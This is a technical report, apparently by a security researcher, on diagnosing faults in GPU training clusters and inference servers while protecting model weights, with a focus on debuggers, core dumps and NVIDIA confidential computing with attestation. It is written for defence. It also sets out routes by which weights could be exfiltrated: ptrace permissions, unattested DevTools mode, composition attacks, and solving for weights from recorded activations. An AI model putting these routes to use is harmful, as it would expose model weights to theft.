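*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closest to sorting failures by the evidence engineers used to solve them. It covers 428 failure reports from a large cloud platform, where the average job used 941 GPUs or similar chips. Users typically tried to fix a problem themselves before reporting it, so these failures were probably harder than average. Diagnosis took an average of 34.7 hours. Engineers usually began with the training logs, then turned to measurements such as GPU load, lost network packets and disk speed.

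When a job hangs, the logs may contain nothing useful. ByteRobust then collects stack traces from all the training processes and groups the identical ones. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so the outliers indicate where the trouble started. In one case, the traces pointed to a group of six machines. ByteRobust replaced all six and restarted the job. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPUs.

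Communication records can narrow the search for a fault to one GPU. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed for Ant Group that counts how many times each GPU sends and receives data, without needing to record the data itself. GPUs taking part in the same exchange should have matching counts, so a mismatch shows where the exchange stopped. On a 1,000-GPU cluster, slow or stuck communication had accounted for 35 percent of interruptions but 59 percent of diagnosis time. With the system, Ant Group located the affected GPUs within six minutes on a 4,000-GPU cluster.

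Timing traces help with jobs that slow down without failing. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-GPU job at Tencent that lost about 23,758 GPU-hours, 7 percent of its total, to such slowdowns. Tencent's system continuously records when each GPU kernel starts and how long it runs, and slows training by less than 2 percent.

| Evidence | What it solved | Does it contain weights? |
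|---|---|---|
| Logs and health metrics | 53.9% of the failures in Jiang and colleagues' study from logs alone; 36.0% from logs with other monitoring data | No |
| Stack traces | 24 of 300 incidents in two large ByteDance jobs | No |
| Communication records | 97.8% of about 1,500 hangs that Meta caused deliberately as a test | No |
| Timing traces | Five case studies at Tencent | No |
| Lightweight core dumps | Crashes and hangs in vLLM; no figures for training clusters | At most a few values |
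| Contents of device memory | No confirmed case | Yes |

None of these studies counts how often engineers needed the values in device memory, but the figures suggest that they seldom did. The most complete breakdown is for the two ByteDance jobs. Automated checks led to the removal of faulty machines in 199 of the 300 incidents, and stack traces did so in another 24. Engineers solved 26 by undoing a recent code change, and the remaining 51 were restarts for planned changes. None of these methods requires looking at the weights. However, the breakdown covers only incidents that ByteRobust resolved, and it comes from a paper by the people who built ByteRobust.

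Memory contents could have been useful for the 10.1 percent of failures in Jiang and colleagues' study where the logs contained no clues, but the study doesn't specify what engineers used instead. In Meta's record, they would most likely have been useful for the 37 interruptions involving numerical errors or silent data corruption, 5.5 percent of the total. Meta traced these to seven servers in investigations that took several hours to several days.

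Weight values did matter in one of these investigations, in which 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta's engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether the engineers found the values in device memory or in a checkpoint.

On this evidence, engineers might have needed to inspect device memory in around 5 percent of failures, and probably in far fewer. The share could be higher than 5 percent, though, because a wrong number in memory can also cause an ordinary crash.

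### Permissions and copies that remain

Even tools that don't output weights can need permissions that would expose them. ByteRobust and Tencent's system both collect stack traces with py-spy, a program that reads a Python process's memory to find which functions the process is running. On Linux, this generally requires the same permission as attaching a debugger. An intruder who took over the tracing service could use that permission to read weights from host memory.

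A training cluster often holds many of the model's weights in host memory. ByteRobust, for example, can save a checkpoint after every training step and keep copies in the host memory of both the original machine and another one. So it makes sense to give the permission py-spy needs to a single audited service that passes on only the stack traces, instead of to every engineer who might need one.

These checkpoints also weaken the argument for banning debuggers from training clusters. An engineer who can already open the checkpoints doesn't need a debugger to copy the model, so banning debuggers while leaving checkpoints widely readable makes faults harder to fix and does little to protect the weights.

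### What slower diagnosis costs

Suppose one GPU in a 32,000-GPU job starts to corrupt data. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the machines responsible for such a fault, so let eight hours be the time with all the tools available. Assume that a ban on reading memory extends the search to 24 hours, and that a GPU costs $3 an hour. If the whole cluster waits, the ban costs:

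32,000 GPUs × 16 extra hours × $3 = $1.54 million

The same delay for each of Meta's seven faulty servers would cost $10.8 million. If the job keeps running during the search, the GPUs aren't idle, but the company may have to discard their work and repeat it from an older checkpoint.

The cost is much lower if engineers can narrow the fault down to a few machines. ByteRobust can remove a suspect group of eight machines from a 9,600-GPU job, replace them with spares and resume training. Only 64 GPUs then sit idle during the investigation, so the extra 16 hours cost about $3,100. ByteDance deliberately removes some healthy machines because a precise diagnosis would leave too many other GPUs idle.

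Silent data corruption is the hardest fault to narrow down, so the effect of a ban probably lies between these two figures. With ByteRobust, incidents involving NaN values took 71 minutes to resolve on average and two hours at most, compared with about a minute and a half for a CUDA error. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70 percent of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters. Wan and colleagues note that diagnostic tools tend to lag behind new GPUs, so there is good reason to keep the alternatives during a cluster's first months.

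### Keeping the tools under restriction

A company could give an engineer temporary access, such as the right to debug one job on named machines for eight hours, instead of banning debuggers or allowing them permanently. When the time runs out, the system should close any open session, because withdrawing a permission doesn't necessarily end a session already in progress. It should also restore any ptrace restrictions that were relaxed.

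GPU core dumps are harder to turn off, because the environment variables that enable them stay in force until the job restarts. But large training jobs restart often. ByteDance already holds back non-urgent code changes until the next interruption, or for 24 hours by default, and a company could remove the dump settings when it restarts the job to apply such changes.

Only requests to read memory need a second person's approval; requiring it for every failure would be a heavy burden. If Meta's servers have eight GPUs each, its reported failure rate implies that the 678 interruptions occurred over about 74 days. The 37 numerical interruptions would then have occurred about once every two days, and a new faulty server would have appeared every ten or eleven days. A second engineer on call could handle that many requests, even at night. No published failure study seems to have measured how much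 such approvals slow engineers down.

Engineers should limit any full dump to the suspect GPUs and keep it on the cluster, where they can analyse it. A full dump from all 9,600 of ByteDance's 80 GB GPUs could take up 768 TB and would be of little use for fixing a fault quickly.

Engineers may need only a small part of a dump. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes an OpenAI investigation that used host core dumps from a data service for ChatGPT, not a training cluster. The logs couldn't reliably separate two kinds of crash. ChatGPT wrote a script that downloaded only the beginning of each dump and extracted the CPU's register values. The engineers ran it on every production dump from the previous year and found that one set of crashes came from a single faulty machine and the other from an 18-year-old bug in a software library.

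OpenAI then added the registers to its crash logs, so engineers could recognise the hardware fault without a dump if it happened again. The investigation depended on a year of old dumps, which is an argument against deleting everything quickly. A company could extract the registers and stack traces when the dump is created, keep those for years, and delete the rest within days. Bronson says ChatGPT wrote the script, but he doesn't describe an AI agent with its own access to the dumps.

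Even an investigation that depends on weight values may need very few of them. The 32 weights in Meta's case take up 128 bytes, at four bytes each. A program on the cluster could check all the weights for impossible values and report only the position and size of each outlier. RAND recommends narrow, pre-approved functions like this one, and the output would be far below RAND's suggested monthly quota. The program should cap the number of values it returns. Otherwise, someone could set the threshold so low that every weight counted as an outlier.

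### Which faults vanish with random weights

Engineers can also try to reproduce a fault with random weights, then use any debugger on that run. This works for faults that don't depend on the values of the weights, such as a broken network link, a hang caused by GPUs attempting mismatched exchanges, or a GPU kernel that miscalculates the size of an array, as in vLLM's MRope bug.

ByteDance uses a similar approach to find faulty GPUs after a NaN error. Each machine loads the same predefined weights into a reference model with the same type of structure as the real one, then runs one training step on a fixed input. Any machine whose result differs by even one bit is suspect. Meta compares checkpoints from repeated runs that should be identical. Engineers could compare them using checksums, short codes computed from the data, without viewing the weights.

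Other faults may disappear when the weights change:

- Numbers that grow too large after weeks of training may stay within range in a random model.
- Random weights may spread the work more evenly in a mixture-of-experts model and hide a shortage of memory.
- Some defective GPUs miscalculate only with particular inputs.
- Corrupted weights, like the 32 at Meta, disappear as soon as someone replaces them.

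The GPT-4.5 bug might also have disappeared with random weights. It depended on the distribution of the data, and random weights produce different intermediate results even if the training text stays the same.

Wan and colleagues make a related point about standard stress tests, which don't reproduce the real job's patterns of calculation and communication. Their last resort is to rerun a shortened version of the job on groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it works like this:

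1. Engineers divide the machines into six groups of four consecutive numbers and run the job on each group. Suppose it fails on machines 12 to 15.
2. They regroup the machines by taking every sixth number and run the job again. Suppose it fails on machines 1, 7, 13 and 19.
3. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups, so they remove it.

This method requires the fault to recur in both runs. It also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which ByteDance says is typical of silent data corruption. ByteDance needed the method for only 1.23 percent of failures in 19 of its largest jobs. Wan and colleagues don't specify whether the shortened model keeps the real weights. If a fault depends on trained values, engineers could first try a checkpoint from early in training, which is worth much less to a thief, and request the current weights only if the fault doesn't reappear.

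## Finding faults in production inference: Anthropic in 2025

A fault on a training cluster usually stops the job or shows up in numbers that engineers already watch, but a fault on a production inference node may only make some answers worse, without producing an error message. Anthropic had several such faults at once in August and September 2025, which lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. In accounts of similar faults at Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, the faults were found through users' reports, tests and simulations, with no mention of a debugger on a live server.

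### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice on the company's status page, gives dates for two of the faults. The first began on 5 August and affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Its impact grew from 29 August, and it ended on 4 September. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 3 between 26 August and 5 September.

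Anthropic opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. By 12 September it had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations. On 17 September it closed the incident and published a separate technical postmortem covering three issues. In the incident notice, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to "identify and isolate" the bugs. It attributes the faults to unrelated bugs and denies that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand. The notice doesn't include the causes, the hardware involved or the exact share of requests affected.

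The dates may partly explain why diagnosis was slow. A Sonnet 4 user who complained at the end of August could have hit either fault, and fixing one wouldn't have ended the complaints. The first fault was also at its mildest for 24 days, when its bad answers would have been hard to tell from a model's ordinary mistakes.

### Later cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu AI

In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team found several small faults but no single large one. One fault, in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce next, sometimes made Codex switch languages mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

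In spring 2026, users complained again, this time about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, and the company could immediately rule out the servers that run the model. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which also made the code worse.

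Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the idle-session bug. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the engineers trying to reproduce it. Anthropic also lost goodwill because detection was slow. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, and an AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

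The Chinese developer Zhipu AI traced a fault to its inference servers after users of its GLM-5 models saw garbled text and repetition during long coding tasks. The company described the search in a post that traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April. According to an unsigned news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers couldn't reproduce the fault locally. It appeared only when they simulated production conditions and raised the load, and then in just three to five of every 10,000 requests. The servers kept a cache of already processed text, and one group of servers could reuse part of that memory for a new request before another group had finished writing to it for the old one.

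| Fault | What it affected | How long it lasted | What led engineers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, first fault | A small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests | 30 days | User reports, at least in part |
| Anthropic 2025, second fault | Some requests to three models | 10 days | User reports, at least in part |
| OpenAI 2025, token restriction | Under 0.25% of sessions | Not given | A review of the software, later matched to user reports |
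| Anthropic 2026, lost reasoning | Sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days | User reports |
| Anthropic 2026, short answers | Claude Code with three models | 4 days | A broader set of tests |
| Zhipu AI 2026, cache conflict | 3 to 5 in 10,000 requests under simulated load | Weeks of investigation | User reports, then simulated load |

### Would a live debugger have helped?

Anthropic's notice about its 2025 faults doesn't describe the engineers' tools, so it is unclear whether they needed to read GPU memory to find the faults. They almost certainly didn't need to for the 2026 faults in Claude Code, because the model was correctly processing the wrong input and GPU memory would have looked normal.

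Zhipu AI's fault is a better test, since the wrong data was in memory. But an engineer who stopped a server at random would probably have seen nothing wrong. Four answers in 10,000 were bad, so an engineer would have to check about 7,500 requests for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. A breakpoint would also change the timing that the fault depends on. A debugger becomes more useful once engineers suspect the cache and want to confirm it, and by then they can reproduce the fault on a machine that serves no users.

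In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source inference engines. The bugs had made answers worse without producing an error message. In more than 60 percent of cases, developers switched settings on and off or wrote a small test that reproduced the bug. In about half, they compared the results with those of another engine. They also looked at activations and searched past versions of the code for the change that had introduced the bug.

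These methods can still be slow. A bug in vLLM made Google's Gemma 3 model lose almost 30 percent of its accuracy on a standard test, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. Some of Gemma 3's layers are meant to use only recent text, and vLLM had applied that limit to all of them. The weights were correct, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the bug.

Gu and colleagues also assembled 17 reproducible bugs as a test set, and in three of them the software had loaded some weights incorrectly, in the wrong format or not at all. Such errors are the best argument for letting engineers look at device memory on an inference server. However, an approved program that reports only checksums of the weights could also find them. The expected checksums should come from an independent loading program, because comparing servers with each other would miss a loading bug they all share.

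### Protecting conversations and protecting weights

A company may restrict its engineers' access to users' conversations. This protects privacy but can slow diagnosis, because engineers can't read the bad answers. The restriction doesn't protect the weights, which aren't in the conversation logs, and an engineer without access to conversations may still be allowed to attach a debugger to the model.

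Banning debuggers and full memory dumps from production inference nodes protects the weights and the conversation data cached beside them, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading logged conversations. A security team should therefore write and audit the ban separately from the privacy rule that limits who can read those logs. Otherwise, a company could relax the privacy rule to speed up a quality investigation and accidentally grant access to the servers too.

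Voluntary reports ease the conflict. Codex and Claude Code both have a feedback command that lets users send the developer an example of a problem. OpenAI's engineers extended the Codex command so that they could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. An engineer then has the failing input and the machine's identity without access to other users' conversations or to the weights. But people report what they notice, so they are more likely to complain about a sentence that turns into Korean than about slightly worse code.

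### Quality tests on production servers

A company can continuously send its own test questions to its production servers and check the answers. OpenAI did this for each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. It also trained models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour. The models used the hardware, the software version and other details, and their results gave the finding some support. OpenAI removed the older machines from service. Tibo doesn't explain what was wrong with them.

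Detecting a small fault requires a large test. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of the test questions correctly. A company needs roughly 1,400 questions before a change and another 1,400 after it to distinguish a fall to 77 percent from chance at two standard errors. If a fault ruins only 1 percent of answers, the score falls to 79.2 percent, and each test needs about 20,000 questions. Running that many on every server would be expensive. Repeating the same questions reduces the number needed, but also raises the chance that the test never triggers the fault.

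The tests must also resemble real use. Anthropic's evaluations didn't initially reproduce any of the three problems in Claude Code, and a test made up of single questions would never leave a session idle for an hour. The instruction to write short answers had gone through weeks of internal testing, but a 3 percent drop appeared in one test only when engineers removed the lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests.

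Zhipu AI instead monitors statistics that its servers already produce during speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the full model accept or reject them. Garbled text coincided with unusually few accepted tokens, and repetition with unusually many. The servers now abort an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 once the answer has passed 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96 percent. This check covers every request, though it misses answers that are fluent but wrong. An operator needs to see only the two numbers, neither of which reveals weights or conversations.

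### Staged rollouts

In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and waits before extending it. Anthropic added gradual rollouts and waiting periods in 2026 for changes that might make the model less capable. If complaints rise in the first group, the company can undo the change without knowing how it caused the problem.

A rare fault can go undetected. If 10,000 sessions get the change and it damages 0.25 percent of them, only 25 sessions go wrong, and most of those users won't send a report. The method also works poorly when several changes are released together. Anthropic released the instruction on short answers on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who disliked the results couldn't tell which was responsible. In the same period, the three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general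 decline.

OpenAI's engineers had to simplify a similarly complicated setup. They removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn a feature on for some users, and planned to remove another 80. They also moved all employees to the version of Codex that customers used, so that staff would encounter the same faults.

### Removing a server from service

An operator can often restore service before anyone understands the fault. In March 2026 a network problem disrupted communication between parts of Anthropic's serving system, and errors rose for two Claude models. According to *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of the company's incident notice, Anthropic ended the incident after almost ten hours by moving the affected work to healthy infrastructure.

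That fault produced errors that operators could count, but silent data corruption, which also affects training clusters, may not trigger any alarm. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-centre GPU, notes that such corruption can arise in parts of the chip without hardware protection. Operators can look for a GPU that silently corrupts data by comparing machines' results on the same input, as ByteDance does in training, although a GPU that fails only occasionally may pass. If the cause is a software bug, the replacement server will have it too.

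Once engineers have disconnected the removed server from users, erased its memory and loaded a public model, they can safely use a debugger on it if the fault persists. Erasing the memory may destroy evidence, so a company might save the logs and checksums first.

### Reproducing the fault on an isolated machine

Most of the bugs that Gu and colleagues studied led to some form of small reproduction. Their own system, EKKA, automates a further step. It runs the same model in the faulty engine and in a slower reference engine, records the output of each component, and looks for the first component where the two diverge and stay apart. Some difference is normal because the engines round numbers, so EKKA calculates:

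error ratio = (faulty engine's distance from the exact result) ÷ (reference engine's distance from the exact result)

The "exact" result comes from running the reference engine at full precision. A ratio near 1 means rounding explains the difference. The ratio was at most 1.41 in 99 percent of comparisons between correct components, and ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000 for faulty components. On the 17 test bugs, EKKA included the faulty component among its top three suspects 80 percent of the time on the first attempt, for about $30 per bug.

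EKKA reads activations, which are safer to expose than weights, but someone who records enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weight matrix. For a matrix of 16,384 by 65,536, they would need at least 16,384 independent inputs, and the recorded outputs alone would contain at least as many numbers as the matrix. A short test prompt provides far fewer inputs, and a cap on total output across runs would stop a thief from collecting enough.

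The main weakness of an isolated machine is that it may lack the conditions that cause the fault. Gu and colleagues left out 24 of the 36 suitable bugs in their study, mostly because they were hard to reproduce. Nine involved models too large for the researchers' hardware, and seven occurred only on particular GPUs. Several of the bugs they reproduced appeared only when the engine split a model across GPUs, so a test on one GPU would have missed them. A large AI company can afford to keep a few complete servers of each type for isolated testing.

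Production load is harder to imitate. EKKA is less suited to timing bugs and corrupted hardware because these faults don't recur consistently. Zhipu AI reproduced its timing bug by sending artificial traffic to a simulated production system, which suggests that the isolated environment should include several servers and a realistic stream of synthetic requests.

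## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which turns the tools off

A company can forbid debuggers on its production inference nodes, but an administrator with root access to the host can ignore the rule. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode enforces much of that rule in hardware. The GPU blocks the host from reading device memory and disables performance counters and most developer tools, though software running in the same protected environment as the weights can still copy them.

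### From a protected virtual machine to a running model

The mode builds on confidential virtual machines, which recent server CPUs from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) can run. Their memory is protected from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host. Anyone who reads this memory from outside the virtual machine gets only encrypted data, according to the software company Red Hat (2026). This applies to the GPU too, so it needs a secure way to exchange data with the virtual machine.

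Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how two generations of NVIDIA's chips do this. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The host turns the mode on and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware erases the GPU's memory and sets up a hardware firewall against the host.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key that the host doesn't learn.
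4. The GPU produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings. Checking this report is called attestation.
5. Once the GPU has passed, CUDA programs can run.
6. When the virtual machine shuts down, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware erases its memory again.

To load the weights, the driver encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. An administrator who copies the bounce buffer gets only encrypted data. Blackwell GPUs paired with a suitable CPU can instead encrypt the connection and skip the buffer.

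The weights are still unencrypted in the H100's device memory, where the firewall protects them from the host. NVIDIA said in a 2023 post that it considers this memory, which is in the same package as the chip, safe from everyday physical attack tools.

The host also controls whether the mode is on, but a change takes effect only after a reset, which erases the weights. To read them, an administrator would have to get the server to load them again in a weaker mode, which attestation can prevent.

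The one-terabyte model needs eight GPUs, and NVIDIA added support for that many in stages. Eight Hopper GPUs can share a virtual machine in a variant called Protected PCIe, but the links between them are unencrypted. As of its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. It now supports up to eight, with encrypted links. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

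### Off, On and DevTools

The GPU has three settings, which affect the tools as follows.

| | Off | On | DevTools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Host blocked from device memory | No | Yes | Don't rely on it |
| Performance counters | Available | Disabled | Available |
| GPU core dumps | Available | Unavailable | Available |
| Nsight Systems | Available | Blocked | Available |
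| Nsight Compute | Available | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Suitable for real weights | Only with other protection | Yes | No |

NVIDIA disables the counters in On mode because they can serve as a side channel, so a monitoring agent such as DCGM would presumably lose its tensor-core readings. Confidential computing mode also closes two routes that bypass the operating system: JTAG, a hardware debugging interface on the chip, and the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance. The controller can still report the GPU's health, but it cannot access the data.

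Engineers still get some information about a crash in On mode, because the GPU sends encrypted details of exceptions to the driver inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's guides to the mode don't specify whether the `log_only` option works. It may not, since it belongs to the core dump feature, so operators should test it.

### Which profiler DevTools mode is for

NVIDIA's documents seem to contradict each other about profiling. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that DevTools mode exists because developers need to profile their programs. But NVIDIA lists as a known issue that Nsight Compute doesn't support profiling in any confidential computing mode.

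The two statements probably applied at the same time. NVIDIA described DevTools mode in 2023 and last revised its overview in August 2025. The list of known issues is undated, but it mentions driver version 580, which also appears in NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025, so the restriction isn't left over from before DevTools mode.

They are compatible because they concern different tools. According to the 2023 post, the Nsight Systems trace can run in DevTools mode. Nsight Systems generally doesn't copy the weights, but Nsight Compute may. An engineer who needs Nsight Compute should therefore set the GPU's confidential computing mode to Off and use a model with random weights. Nsight Compute may still run in DevTools mode even though it is unsupported there, so a defender shouldn't rely on it failing.

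In a later guide for operators, NVIDIA (2025) says that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems "in CC mode", which must mean the On setting. None of these documents mentions cuda-gdb by name.

NVIDIA is also inconsistent about how much protection remains in DevTools mode. The 2023 post describes it as having "security protections disabled", while the 2025 overview says that all the encryption paths stay enabled and only the counters become accessible. Both could be true if the GPU lowers its firewalls but keeps encrypting transfers so that timings match On mode. It is safest to assume that DevTools mode does not protect the weights from the host.

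An operator could end up in DevTools mode by accident. In *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user noticed that the example in NVIDIA's deployment guide sets the GPU to DevTools and asked whether On was possible. On was available, but the driver failed when the user tried it. A team with the same problem and a deadline might be tempted to go back to DevTools because it worked.

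### How a key server can refuse

The driver won't detect this mistake. In On mode, the driver accepts no work until something sets a "ready" bit on the GPU. Attestation software normally does this, but users can also set the bit by hand. In DevTools mode the bit is set from the start, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue, so the GPU will run a model without any attestation.

However, a GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation if somebody checks. A company can make that check unavoidable by keeping the weights encrypted in storage and giving the decryption key only to machines that pass. For the one-terabyte model, the exchange could go like this:

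1. A server starts a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, which asks the key server for the decryption key. The key server replies with a random number that it will never use again.
2. The virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPUs. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can submit an old report from a day when the machine was in On mode.
3. The virtual machine sends the evidence to a verification service. Intel offers one that checks the CPU itself and passes the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. One request can cover all eight GPUs.
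4. NVIDIA's service compares the GPUs' firmware and driver with reference values for approved versions.
5. The key server receives a signed result. In the format that NVIDIA uses, this contains an overall verdict and separate details for each GPU.
6. The key server checks the signature, the random number and the details against the company's policy. If everything matches, it sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and loads them.

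If an engineer leaves one of a machine's eight GPUs in DevTools mode, that GPU fails attestation and the key server withholds the decryption key, so the weights never reach the machine in readable form. The engineer can still profile a model with random weights on that machine, because random weights require no key.

The policy should require every device to pass. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in each GPU's result, which include secure boot and debug status, and a company can require specific values for both. The company also needs to check the CPU evidence, because Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines have their own debug setting, which lets the host read the virtual machine's memory. To test the policy, a company can start a spare server with one GPU in DevTools mode and confirm that the key server rejects it.

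Operators don't have to build all this themselves. NVIDIA explains how to connect its verification service to Trustee, an open-source program that releases secrets only after attestation succeeds, and tells operators to run Trustee in a trusted environment. Anyone who can edit the key server's policy can make it accept DevTools mode, so the administrators of the inference servers shouldn't also run the key server.

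Companies that use several clouds may have to handle attestation results in different formats. The draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a format for combined CPU and GPU results on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay users' requests, but it provides little evidence about the virtual machine's state afterwards. If an intruder breaks into the machine an hour later, the key server has already released the key and can't take it back.

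### What the mode costs

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's 2026 tests on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision on the SGLang inference engine. It varied the number of simultaneous requests and the prompt length, and kept each answer at 1,024 tokens.

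| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to" 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reach that figure. In the worst case, a company with 1,000 GPUs would need about 81 more to serve the same traffic. The extra GPUs would be expensive, but probably acceptable for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

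According to NVIDIA, the main source of slowdown during inference is the extra encryption work each time the CPU launches something on the GPU. Small pieces of work therefore slow down more. This fits the results for 16 or more requests, where long prompts slowed down less than short ones, but not the results for four and eight requests.

Some companies could see a larger slowdown than NVIDIA reports. NVIDIA's baseline also ran in a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from moving to one. The tests also used recent changes to SGLang and FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels. FlashInfer tries several kernels and keeps the fastest, but its usual timer is unreliable in On mode, so developers replaced it. Servers running older software might end up with slower kernels and lose more performance. NVIDIA also says it measured the delay before the first token, but it omits this from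 its table of results.

These are the vendor's figures for its own product. No one seems to have published an independent measurement of the mode on Blackwell Ultra, so a company should test its own model with the mode on and off before planning capacity.

Loading the weights also takes longer. In 2023 NVIDIA measured encrypted transfers to an H100 at about 4 GB a second. At that rate, the one-terabyte model would take just over four minutes to load, or about half a minute if all eight GPUs could load at full speed at once. The delay is minor for a server that runs for weeks but matters more if the server often switches between models.

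NVIDIA's guide for operators lists many functions that don't work in confidential computing mode, including GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write device memory directly. Large training jobs rely on it to exchange data between servers, so the inference results are a poor guide to how much the mode would slow a training cluster. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Stephen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the move to the mode as seamless for end users, which may be true of a typical inference program.

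### What software inside can still do

On mode blocks the tools, but NVIDIA still supports the ordinary function that copies data from GPU memory to host memory, because the model's answers leave the GPU through it. Code in the model's process can therefore copy the weights into the virtual machine's memory, and an administrator of the virtual machine can change which code that process runs.

Crash handlers inside the virtual machine also keep working. If one saves a core dump of CPU memory to an unencrypted disk, the host's administrator can read any offloaded weights or decryption key in it, even though they couldn't read the same data in memory. So the virtual machine needs an encrypted disk as well as the same dump settings as an ordinary server.

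Attestation can help if it covers the software as well as the hardware. The key server can require an approved virtual machine image that has no debugger, no remote login and no way for engineers to install programs. The weights' security then depends on who can change that image. A paper on confidential inference published by Anthropic treats the environment where the protected software is developed and built as a component of the system, with its own design principles.

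The CPU's protection can have flaws too. Version 1.5 of Intel's TDX added 34,862 lines of code, and every addition gives attackers more to search. Google reviewed that version and found vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed. Google saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Operators should therefore make the key server reject outdated CPU firmware as well as outdated GPU firmware.

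Confidential computing mode covers only some physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic ones, such as a device that records traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" without drawing a precise line between the two. A company that rents servers in somebody else's building relies on the building's guards to prevent the excluded attacks. NVIDIA also excludes denial of service. The host can always cut the power, which interrupts the service but doesn't expose the weights.

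### The gaps in the SL5 Standard

RAND lists confidential computing as a measure for SL4, one level below the top. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains what is missing for SL5. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and data centres to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The draft puts every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single building. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's GPUs don't meet an enclave's needs. On Blackwell, device memory isolation and code checking depend on the CPU's protected environment, so a flaw there could undermine the GPU's defences too. The draft requires the GPU to control this isolation itself, whatever the host does. It also requires tamper protection for the parts of the chip that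 hold unencrypted data, possibly including automatic erasure.

An attacker could also combine several permitted operations to extract data, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. For example, one operation might copy some weights into the buffer for answers, and another might send that buffer to the host. Each is harmless in normal use. The GPU could accept only approved sequences of operations, as researchers proposed in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Developers could instead merge the operations into larger GPU kernels and verify that these can't leak data, even in combination. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such methods are practical for training, inference and interpretability research.

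The draft has no specific rules for debug interfaces, crash dumps or diagnostic data. Several of its general rules would still restrict the tools:

- **Approved software only.** Weight Enclaves run nothing that the company hasn't tested and signed, which keeps out cuda-gdb and Nsight unless somebody approves them.
- **No interactive coding.** The draft bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves. A live debugging session arguably falls under this ban, but a company could disagree.
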